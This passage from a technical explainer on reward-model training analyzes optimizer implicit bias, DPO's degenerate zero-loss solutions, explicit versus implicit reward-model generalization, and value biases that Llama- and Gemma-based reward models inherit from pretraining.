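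Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to classify digits as even or odd, using 2,048 images and training until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent achieved the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and a momentum version of sign descent achieved the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon achieved the largest margin in its own norm. The pattern also held for networks with ReLU activations, which aren't smooth and appear to violate the extra condition the proof would need.

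Transformers are not homogeneous in this sense, so these theorems don't cover standard reward models. Some results exist for gradient descent on non-homogeneous networks, but Gronich and Vardi list other optimizers as an open question. The theorems also describe a limit in which the weights grow without bound, whereas weight decay, which AdamW applies, keeps them finite. Even without weight decay, fine-tuning for an epoch or two may leave a network close to its pretrained weights.

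### New responses are scored by similarity

For a linear score, we can trace exactly how the labels affect a response that nobody compared. In the limit of gradient descent, its score is proportional to

ŵ · h = Σ αₙ (⟨hₙ⁺, h⟩ − ⟨hₙ⁻, h⟩),

where the sum runs over the comparisons with the smallest gap. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ measures similarity. A response scores highly if it resembles the chosen responses in those comparisons more than the rejected ones. For almost every dataset, the number of comparisons in the sum is no larger than the number of dimensions of h.

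Before the limit, the weights are the same kind of sum, but with every comparison included and the starting weights added. This explains why gradient descent starting from zero never ranks the new pair (1.5, −1) correctly. The pair's inner product is −1.5 with (1, 3) and −0.5 with (1, 2), so every step lowers its score gap.

Labels still matter a great deal. If the judges also compare the new pair and choose the better, shorter response, gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent all approach the same weights, (0.75, 0.125). Adding one comparison in which quality and length favor different responses has removed the optimizer's influence. The weights still don't fully match the judges' rule, because they reward length, and a response that is 0.1 better and 1 shorter than another would lose to it. In a representation with thousands of dimensions, one extra comparison would rarely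 be enough to remove the optimizer's influence.

The scale of the features matters too. If we measure length in units ten times as large, the original difference vectors become (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.2). The responses and labels are the same, but similarity now depends mainly on quality, so gradient descent puts most of its weight on quality and gives the new pair a gap of +1.42.

If a new pair's difference vector is perpendicular to all the training ones, the labels don't affect its score gap, which stays at the value set by the starting weights. With 1,000 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to all the training ones form a subspace of at least 3,096 dimensions.

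Razin and colleagues used Soudry and colleagues' theorem to prove that an explicit reward model with fixed hidden states eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the maximum-margin direction does. They then tested this on paraphrases of the responses in the agree-or-disagree dataset, and the explicit models that had fitted the original dataset exactly ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. The maximum-margin direction computed from hidden states ranked 100% of these pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% for base models. The theorem didn't strictly apply because the experiment trained all the weights, but its prediction held.

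### Pairs that are far apart get larger updates

Before a model reaches an exact fit, geometry also affects how much it learns from each comparison. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that the gradient for the final linear layer has length

(1 − σ(gap)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second is the distance between the two responses' representations. At equal weights, the comparison (1, 3) produces a 41% larger update than (1, 2), although the first factor is the same for both. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound proportional to this distance, under a smoothness assumption. They also found that, across pairs, the distance had a correlation of 0.93 with the score gap's sensitivity to all the network's weights for Gemma-2B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was 0.68 at the start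 of training and 0.93 later.

The effect varies by task. On RewardBench, pairs in the reasoning category had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. Two programs that differ by one wrong variable have nearly the same representation in the network, even though only one of them works.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by that comparison's own distance. Xie and colleagues tested it with two base models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons:

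| Base model and dataset | Reasoning: ordinary loss | Reasoning: NormBT | Overall: ordinary loss | Overall: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

The reasoning gain also appeared in a smaller experiment with five random seeds, averaging 5.2 points with a reported error of 2.1, while safety accuracy was essentially unchanged. In the Llama model trained on Skywork, chat accuracy fell by 2.2 points and safety accuracy by 1.1. A gold reward model gave higher scores to responses picked by the Gemma model trained with NormBT on Unified-Feedback than to those picked by its ordinary counterpart.

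Xie and colleagues trained these models for one epoch and report no exact fit. With frozen representations, fixed positive weights on the comparisons would not change the limiting direction of gradient descent. Weighting one comparison ten times as heavily only raises its eventual gap by about log 10, or 2.3, which becomes negligible as the gaps grow. Close pairs also gain influence late in training without reweighting, because a short difference vector tends to have a small gap. NormBT's benefit therefore probably comes from the path that training takes before an exact fit. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so they don't show how large the gain would be under Adam.

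### When fitting wrong labels does little harm

A maximum-margin solution gives the most influence to the comparisons that are hardest to fit, which often include mislabelled ones. In the quality-and-length example, reversing the label on (1, 2) turns it into (−1, −2). The data are still separable, but gradient descent now approaches (−5, 2), which penalizes quality.

A wrong label can do much less damage when the model has spare dimensions. Suppose ten comparisons share a quality difference of 1, and each also has a private feature of size 3 that no other comparison has. If all the labels are right, gradient descent puts a weight of 0.53 on quality. If one label is wrong, the weight falls only to 0.42. The model fits the wrong label mainly through that comparison's private feature, so it still ranks a new pair correctly if that pair has a different private feature. With k wrong labels, the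 weight on quality is (10 − 2k)/19, which stays positive as long as most labels are right.

Statisticians call this harmless interpolation or benign overfitting. Niladri Chatterji and Philip Long proved in 2021 that a maximum-margin classifier can fit every noisy label and still come close to the best possible error on new data. In their setting, two classes have centres at μ and −μ in d dimensions, with independent noise in every dimension. For n training examples, the main conditions are:

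- d is at least of order n² log n, so that the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular.
- ‖μ‖² is well above √d, so that the shared signal is visible, but no more than of order d/n.
- The fraction of wrong labels is below some small constant.

In this regime, the similarity sum may no longer be limited to a few comparisons. In the private-feature example, all ten comparisons end with a gap of exactly 1, so all ten contribute.

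A typical linear layer fails the first condition on preference data. Even ignoring constants, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for only about 34 comparisons, and Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fitting noise could still be harmless. The label condition is also doubtful because annotators often disagree, though disagreement isn't necessarily error.

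None of the reward-model studies discussed so far reports how strong the shared signal is or how close to perpendicular the noise is. Xie and colleagues' distances show that the lengths of difference vectors vary widely between tasks, whereas in Chatterji and Long's model they are nearly equal. A researcher could measure the similarities between difference vectors from the hidden states of an existing dataset, without training a reward model. They could then flip a known share of the labels and test whether an exact fit makes the ranking of new pairs worse.

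## A language model used as its own reward model

The linear scores in the previous section came from a layer that developers add to a language model only for scoring. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no such layer. It computes the score from the probability that the language model assigns to a response, so training the reward model also trains the policy. Where the comparisons don't determine the scores, they therefore don't determine what the model writes either.

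### From the policy to the score

DPO applies the logistic loss to the score derived in the first section, the policy's scaled log-ratio to the reference model. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))).

If training doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the difference between the log-ratios is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the score gap is only 0.14, and the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.626. A policy with a small β therefore has to change its probabilities a lot before its loss gets close to zero.

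*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a DPO policy is the KL-regularized optimum of its own implicit reward. This is true of any policy, so it isn't evidence that the policy is good. It is more useful to ask how far the preference comparisons determine that reward.

### Zero loss with almost any policy

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, answered this for a simple case in which no response appears in more than one comparison and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They proved that, for any positive β, a policy minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response some probability, however small.

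Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, the reference model gives each of them 25%, and annotators have made one comparison, preferring A to B. The last three policies below all have zero loss.

| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not compared) | D (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concentrated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
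| Runaway | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4999 |

The runaway policy would write A, the response that annotators preferred, about once in 10,000 attempts. Almost all its probability is on responses that nobody judged. Its implicit score for A is −7.8β, well below its 0.69β for C, but its score for B is minus infinity, so it still ranks the only labelled pair, A and B, correctly.

A language model can't give a response a probability of exactly zero, but it can get close enough to make the loss small. If A's probability stays at 0.0001, a loss of 0.01 requires B's probability to fall to about 10⁻⁶ when β is 1, and to about 10⁻²⁴ when β is 0.1. According to Fisch and colleagues, β can limit how fast training reaches a degenerate solution but can't change which solution it reaches.

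They argue that their assumptions are closer to reality than they look, because most pairs have only one or a few annotations and policies have far more parameters than there are comparisons. Richer data would rule these solutions out. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum exists and is unique when a full matrix of preference rates is available and every response has a positive chance of being sampled. In the four-response example, a full matrix would require comparisons involving C and D as well.

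### Where gradient descent goes instead

Training won't necessarily find a policy just because it has zero loss. In the four-response example, suppose each response has a parameter θ and a probability proportional to e^θ. The score gap is then β(θ_A − θ_B), so each gradient step raises θ_A, lowers θ_B by the same amount, and doesn't change the other two. Starting from the reference model, gradient descent therefore approaches the concentrated policy rather than the runaway one. When the loss reaches 0.01, A has 83% of the probability with β = 1 and practically 100% with β = 0.1.

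The outcome changes when responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues studied a bag-of-words policy, which has one parameter per word and ignores word order and context. In an example with a three-word vocabulary ("clear", "vague" and "answer") and two-word responses, annotators prefer "clear answer" to "vague answer". Training raises the parameter for "clear" and lowers the one for "vague", but it never changes the one for "answer" because both responses contain that word.

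At the start, each of the nine possible responses has a probability of 11%. The probability of "clear answer" rises to 16% and then falls, because the policy increasingly produces "clear" for both words. When the score gap reaches 10 with β = 1, "clear answer" has a probability of 0.7% and "clear clear" has 98.7%. With β = 0.1, the policy reaches the same probabilities at a gap of 1, when the loss is still 0.31.

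Fisch and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs in bag-of-words policies trained on one comparison. During training, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises, and probability moves towards responses that repeat the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. The decline is fastest when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early would protect similar pairs but might underfit more distinct ones.

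A real language model uses context and could learn that "clear clear" is a poor response. Even so, several groups have seen the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO training, an effect called likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, used a linear approximation to work out the direction in which DPO moves the weights. If the weights change little, each score gap is roughly a linear function of the change. DPO then becomes logistic regression, with each comparison's feature vector equal to β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction in this space, as it did for linear scores on hidden states.

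The approximation is exact for the bag-of-words policy, and the maximum-margin direction leads to "clear clear". A policy can therefore have a large margin between chosen and rejected responses without writing the chosen ones.

Sasaki and Sato also measured how much each comparison contributes to the update by summing its weight, 1 − σ(gap), over training. On 1,000 comparisons, the top tenth held about 11% of the total weight after one epoch. After 1,000 epochs, the top tenth held 40% for GPT-2 Small and 44% for GPT-2 Medium. Only support vectors should matter in the limit, but the other nine tenths of the comparisons still held more than half of the weight, which fits the logarithmic convergence described in the previous section.

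Weight concentrated much faster in larger models. With all parameters trainable, the top tenth of comparisons held 52% of the weight for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B-Instruct after three epochs. But a comparison that the model still ranks wrongly also gathers weight quickly, so concentration alone doesn't show that these models had reached an exact fit. The evidence is better for a smaller GPT-2 test with 100 comparisons, where the direction of the parameter change gave every comparison a positive gap in the linear approximation. The maximum-margin direction could have at most 14 support vectors for the small model and 11 for the medium one. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of large models.

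### Giving the gap a finite target

A squared loss with a fixed target, as in IPO, stops the gap between the policy's implicit scores for two responses from growing without limit. Fisch and colleagues instead take the target from an explicit reward model trained on the comparisons. They then train the policy with squared error so that its implicit score gap matches the explicit one, a method they call reward model distillation. It can use any pair of responses, labelled or not, because the explicit model supplies the target.

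They prove that distillation recovers the policy that is optimal for the explicit reward, provided the training pairs cover all possible responses. Without that coverage, a finite target doesn't guarantee that result. In the four-response example, suppose the target gap between A and B is log 2 and β is 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.0002 for A and 0.0001 for B meets the target exactly but can put the remaining 0.9997 on C and D.

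Another of their methods adds a penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), for giving low probability to responses that the reference model would write. (The usual KL penalty in RLHF is KL(π ‖ π₀).) If C and D share the remaining probability equally, the policy just described has a penalty of 3.4. A policy with probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/4 also meets the target, but its penalty is 0.03.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the comparisons with a reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward, then selected training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distilled policies earned a higher true reward than DPO and IPO. Ordinary DPO with the KL penalty added did no better than distillation. On a dialogue dataset without the artificial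 length bias, distillation had only a small advantage. A policy distilled from several reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

These results show that distillation can help when the training data have a misleading bias, but they don't show that it helps by preventing infinite gaps. The policies made about five passes over the summaries, and the researchers picked checkpoints on a validation set, so training may have stopped well before an exact fit. Distillation also copies the explicit model's gaps. If that model has fitted one label per pair, the size of those gaps again depends on its loss and when its training stopped.

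### Recognizing a correct answer without being able to write one

Explicit reward models seem to generalize better than implicit ones, even when both fit their training data. One proposed reason is that implicit models have a harder task, because they must raise the probability of good answers to score them highly. They may therefore have to learn to write good answers, while explicit models only have to recognize them.

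Razin and colleagues tested this with the Hamiltonian-cycle task, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with ten vertices. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response in an order that doesn't. They trained the explicit and implicit models from the same starting network, on the same comparisons and with the same loss, for 15 epochs.

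| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test accuracy | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles written | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit models ranked new pairs slightly better than the explicit ones, but they couldn't write a correct cycle for any training or test graph. An implicit model can therefore learn to rank answers without learning to produce them, so the need to generate answers can't be a general explanation for why implicit models do worse.

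The accompanying theorem applies to a model that scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. It shows that the model's probability of writing a correct answer need not grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β) over the reference model's. But the model's odds of writing a correct answer must also grow by at least that factor. With the experiment's β of 0.01, a margin of 0.2 would multiply the odds by nearly 500 million, so a model with that margin could still fail to write a correct cycle only if the reference model had almost no chance of doing so. The theorem may also not apply to the trained models, because an exact fit requires a margin only over wrong answers like those in the data.

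### Scores that follow words and scores that follow meaning

Razin and colleagues explain the difference in generalization with the update formulas given earlier for frozen hidden states. When an explicit model is trained on one response, the change in another response's score depends on that other response's words only through its hidden state. Pretrained hidden states tend to capture meaning, so training usually raises the score of a paraphrase of a chosen response too.

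For an implicit model, each term in the sum over pairs of tokens is the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

(1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p − q + overlap.

Here p is the probability of the other response's token at the training response's position, and q is the probability of the training response's token at the other response's position. The overlap is the dot product of the next-token distributions at the two positions.

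Suppose the model is about to answer a question, and "yes" and "certainly" each have a probability of 50% at both positions. If the chosen response is "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for another "yes" and −0.5 for "certainly". Raising the score of one word lowers the score of its synonym by the same amount, because their probabilities at each position sum to 1.

The same paper proves an exact version of this contrast under strong assumptions. It assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both models can fit the training set, and the learning rate is small enough. Gradient descent then drives both training losses to zero. For any pair of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model gives both the same score, so its accuracy is 50%. The explicit model can still rank such pairs correctly, by the maximum-margin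 result in the previous section.

This happens because each token has its own row of weights in the implicit model's output layer. Training on a comparison between two tokens changes only their rows, so all other rows keep their starting values. The table of scores in the bandit example behaves the same way. In earlier theoretical work, Shawn Im and Yixuan Li found that implicit models can generalize well to new prompts, but they assumed that the responses were the same as in training.

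An implicit model can do worse than chance on longer responses. In the agree-or-disagree experiment, the implicit models ranked all the original responses correctly, on both training and new prompts. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the implicit models ranked nearly all of them in the wrong order. Their accuracy fell to 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones, while the explicit models stayed at 100%.

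The choice of phrases may have made the reversal more extreme. Half the original rejected responses began with "My judgement", and both paraphrased chosen responses began with "My response would be". An implicit model that had learned to avoid "My" as a first word would penalize the paraphrases it should prefer. This would still be evidence that implicit models rely on particular words. But with only two paraphrases on each side, the 2% shouldn't be taken as typical.

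### Results on ordinary preference data

The same researchers also trained both kinds of model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and using three random seeds for each. They trained all the weights for five epochs and checked that the two kinds of model fitted the data about equally well. The fit was nearly exact, with average training accuracy above 99.3% and average loss below 0.04.

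They then tested the models on the original UltraFeedback test set, on paraphrased and translated versions of its responses, and on math and code problems. The table gives average accuracy across the six language models.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
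| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On the original and paraphrased tests, the explicit model scored higher than the implicit one in all 18 matched runs. On math and code, the implicit models did as well or better. They led by 22 points on RewardBench's math problems, where the explicit models scored close to chance.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording, but the accuracies only partly support this. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, by 10.7 points for French compared with 3.0 for the implicit models. The explicit models stayed ahead mainly because they started 10.6 points ahead on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial lead to wording too,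 since new responses from the same dataset express similar content in different words. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

A second experiment provides clearer evidence. Both kinds of model trained on 1,000 comparisons of math solutions from RewardMATH, then ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's math problems, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones only 51.5%. After the same training, though, the implicit models again did better on code, at 74.0% compared with 60.4%. Reliance on particular words would explain why explicit models lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not why implicit models then do better, which Razin and colleagues leave open.

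In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they did rule out two other explanations for the difference between the models. The difference remained when the explicit model scored the average of all the response's hidden states instead of only the last one. It also remained when the implicit score left out the reference model.

A third kind of reward model helps to locate the cause. It reads the prompt and response, then a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. It uses the language model's full output layer, as an implicit model does, but reads the score from a single position after the whole response. Its accuracy was 71.4% on UltraFeedback's test set and 66.6% on average for the paraphrased and translated versions, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. This suggests that adding up the probabilities of the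 response's own words matters more than the size of the output layer. (These models also used a different loss, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

### The same comparison without an exact fit

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had earlier compared the two kinds of model on larger datasets. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena conversations, then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

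Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, implicit and explicit reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs from their own dataset. On the other datasets, the implicit models were 2.8 points less accurate. The largest drop that Lin and colleagues report is 7%, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data. It was also more accurate in two tests with tighter controls on Gemma-2B, one that changed only the source of the prompts and one that changed only the source of the responses.

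Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena was an exception. It scored about one point higher as an implicit model than as an explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another dataset of chat responses. On RewardBench, the Arena-trained implicit model averaged 60.1% and the explicit one 56.3%, and most of the difference came from reasoning problems.

Lin and colleagues chose the number of epochs by validation accuracy, which gave one epoch for explicit models and two for implicit ones. They say that both kinds fitted the training data comparably, but their evidence is accuracy on held-out pairs, which doesn't show an exact fit. Explicit models also had a much smaller advantage on UltraFeedback's own test pairs than in the later study: 2.7 points for Gemma-2B, 2.6 for Gemma-7B and none for Mistral. Implicit models may fall so far behind in the later study because they fit a small dataset almost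 exactly. But the studies also differed in the amount of data, the language models and β, so this is only a guess.

The two studies' results also conflict on reasoning. Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback were more accurate than explicit ones on math and code problems. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, but on the similar problems in RewardBench's reasoning category, it scored 83.0% as an explicit model and 71.7% as an implicit one. The way the score is computed therefore does not by itself give implicit models an advantage on math and code.

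Lin and colleagues also used reward models to label new data for the policy. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write several responses to each new prompt, and used either the explicit or the implicit reward model to pick the best and worst responses for another round of training. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both policies started from the same human and AI-written data and the same comparisons, so the difference came from how each reward model generalized to responses that nobody had judged.

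## The same comparisons on different pretrained models

In the previous section, explicit and implicit reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons, but ranked new responses differently. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different language models also rank new responses differently. A language model is first pretrained to predict a very large body of text. A reward model starts from the pretrained weights, and training on the comparisons only adjusts them.

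### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

In an early controlled test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text each copy saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of assistant replies.

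The table gives the models' average accuracy on held-out comparisons, with the standard deviation across the 25 models. It also shows how often two models gave the same summary the highest score out of 64.

| Parameters | Accuracy, summaries | Accuracy, replies | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 59% | 30% |
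| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 43% | 26% |

Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, but the models often disagreed about which summary was best, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure reliably produces the same accuracy on familiar data but not the same behaviour on other data.

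The models may also have disagreed on familiar data despite their equal accuracy, since two models that are each right 71% of the time could disagree on up to 57% of pairs. When choosing between only two new summaries, 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one 86% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 78% if they didn't. Some of the disagreement when choosing among 64 summaries may therefore come from small differences in score that would rarely affect a choice between two.

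The size of the scores also depended on pretraining. A 3-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 0.67 to a random summary and 2.88 to the one it scored highest out of 64. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those top summaries an average of 2.63, which removed about 11% of the apparent improvement. Models from different runs gave them 2.35, which removed about 24%.

Fine-tuning seeds mattered more in larger models. Models with shared pretraining agreed less as model size increased, which narrowed the difference between the table's last two columns from 29 points to 17.

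Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the summary task with reinforcement learning and sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps. As training went on, each policy adapted to the reward model used to train it, so pairs of reward models ranked its summaries less similarly, particularly when the KL penalty was weak or the two reward models had different pretraining.

### What averaging can remove

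If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of the error. Suppose a model's error on a response has three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One part is common to all models trained on the data, another comes from the pretraining seed, and the last comes from the fine-tuning seed. A single model's error then has a variance of 3. Averaging five models from one pretraining run reduces only the fine-tuning part, from 1 to 0.2, leaving a total of 2.2. Averaging five models from different pretraining runs also reduces the pretraining part to 0.2, leaving 1.4. Adding more models can't bring the total below 1, the variance of the common part.

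The results followed this order. At 3 billion parameters, the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the average of five models with shared pretraining did, and 90.0% when the average of five with different pretraining did. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the reward models' errors and overstate all three figures.

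Errors common to all the models survived averaging. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were in list form, and lists were no more common among chosen replies than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against an average of five differently pretrained models, about half of the policy's replies were lists. (The section on training a policy returns to ensembles.)

Reward models that differ in much more than their random seed still share some errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured biases in five strong reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Averaging scores across models can't remove a bias that points the same way in all of them.

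### One-word answers from Llama and Gemma

The T5 copies shared an architecture and a source of text, but developers usually choose among language models from different companies, which may differ in both. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with others based on Google's Gemma.

They built on exhaustive token search, a method from their earlier work. It pairs a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's fixed vocabulary and records the reward model's score for each answer. This finds the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens exactly, without sampling. One developer had trained reward models on both Gemma and Llama with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest,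 while the Llama-based one favored variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues used two word lists validated by psychologists to test whether this was part of a wider pattern. The Big Two list separates words about individual goals (agency), such as "success" and "skills", from words about relationships (communion), such as "love" and "friends". The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used ten leading public reward models to score the listed words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They didn't score the whole vocabulary here because each word needs its own pass through the network.

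On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 84%.

The preference for agency was only relative. The ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

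The evidence on moral foundations is weaker. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse for questions about the worst thing, but only the difference for care clearly did. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the models may have scored those words higher or lower regardless of the question.

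These ten models differed in size and training method as well as in their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models and then trained their own reward models.

### The difference before preference training

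They took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the usual starting points for reward models, and looked up the log-probability of each of 82 Big Two nouns as an answer to what the best or worst thing is. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The purely pretrained versions showed the same differences, so they existed before either company tuned its model to follow instructions.

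The researchers also examined the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, with Gemma as the reference model. The raw log-ratio is a poor guide to behaviour because it can be large for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.5 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is −0.48. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ has a raw log-ratio of 9.2 but a weighted score of only 0.00000005.

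For the question about the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring token in the shared vocabulary was "Freedom". "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison with instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the difference generally grew with model size. A chance effect of one pretraining seed would be unlikely to recur so consistently.

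### How much preference data it took

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings, using LoRA and two passes over the data. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons in a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

In the Skywork runs, the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was largest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps and then levelled off without disappearing. As it narrowed, words such as "families" and "marriages" rose in the Llama-based model's ranking, and "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's.

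The difference between Llama and Gemma depended little on the source of the data, but shrank substantially with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That figure is specific to these two models and two dimensions of value. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two remained after about 100,000 comparisons, and did not narrow at all during the Skywork run.

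Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had added a regularizer to preserve each network's ability to generate text, and this may also have preserved the network's biases.

The training results come from a single question, with fixed random seeds. Changing the seed alone changed which responses the T5 models scored highest, so repeated runs with different seeds would help distinguish a small remaining difference from chance.

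### How a preference survives without any labels about it

An explicit reward model's final layer is new, so it can't inherit a preference for "Love" or "Freedom" from pretraining. The preference has to come from how the pretrained network represents the two words.

Suppose two networks represent each answer with two numbers. The first measures how much the answer resembles good answers in general, and the second runs from communion (−1) to agency (+1). Network A represents "Love" as (2, −1) and "Freedom" as (1, 1), while network B represents "Love" as (1, −1) and "Freedom" as (2, 1). All the comparisons are about other topics. In each one, the chosen response is 1 higher than the rejected response on the first number and equal on the second, so the difference vector is (1, 0).

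Gradient descent on a linear layer, starting from zero, approaches the weights (1, 0) for both networks when they are scaled so that the smallest gap is 1. Both networks fit every label exactly. But A scores "Love" 1 point above "Freedom", and B scores it 1 point below, because each network scores a new answer by its similarity to the training responses.

Adding one comparison in which annotators preferred "Freedom" to "Love" changes the weights for A to (1, 1) and leaves those for B at (1, 0). Both networks then score "Freedom" 1 point higher than "Love", which resolves a disagreement that no number of irrelevant comparisons would have resolved.

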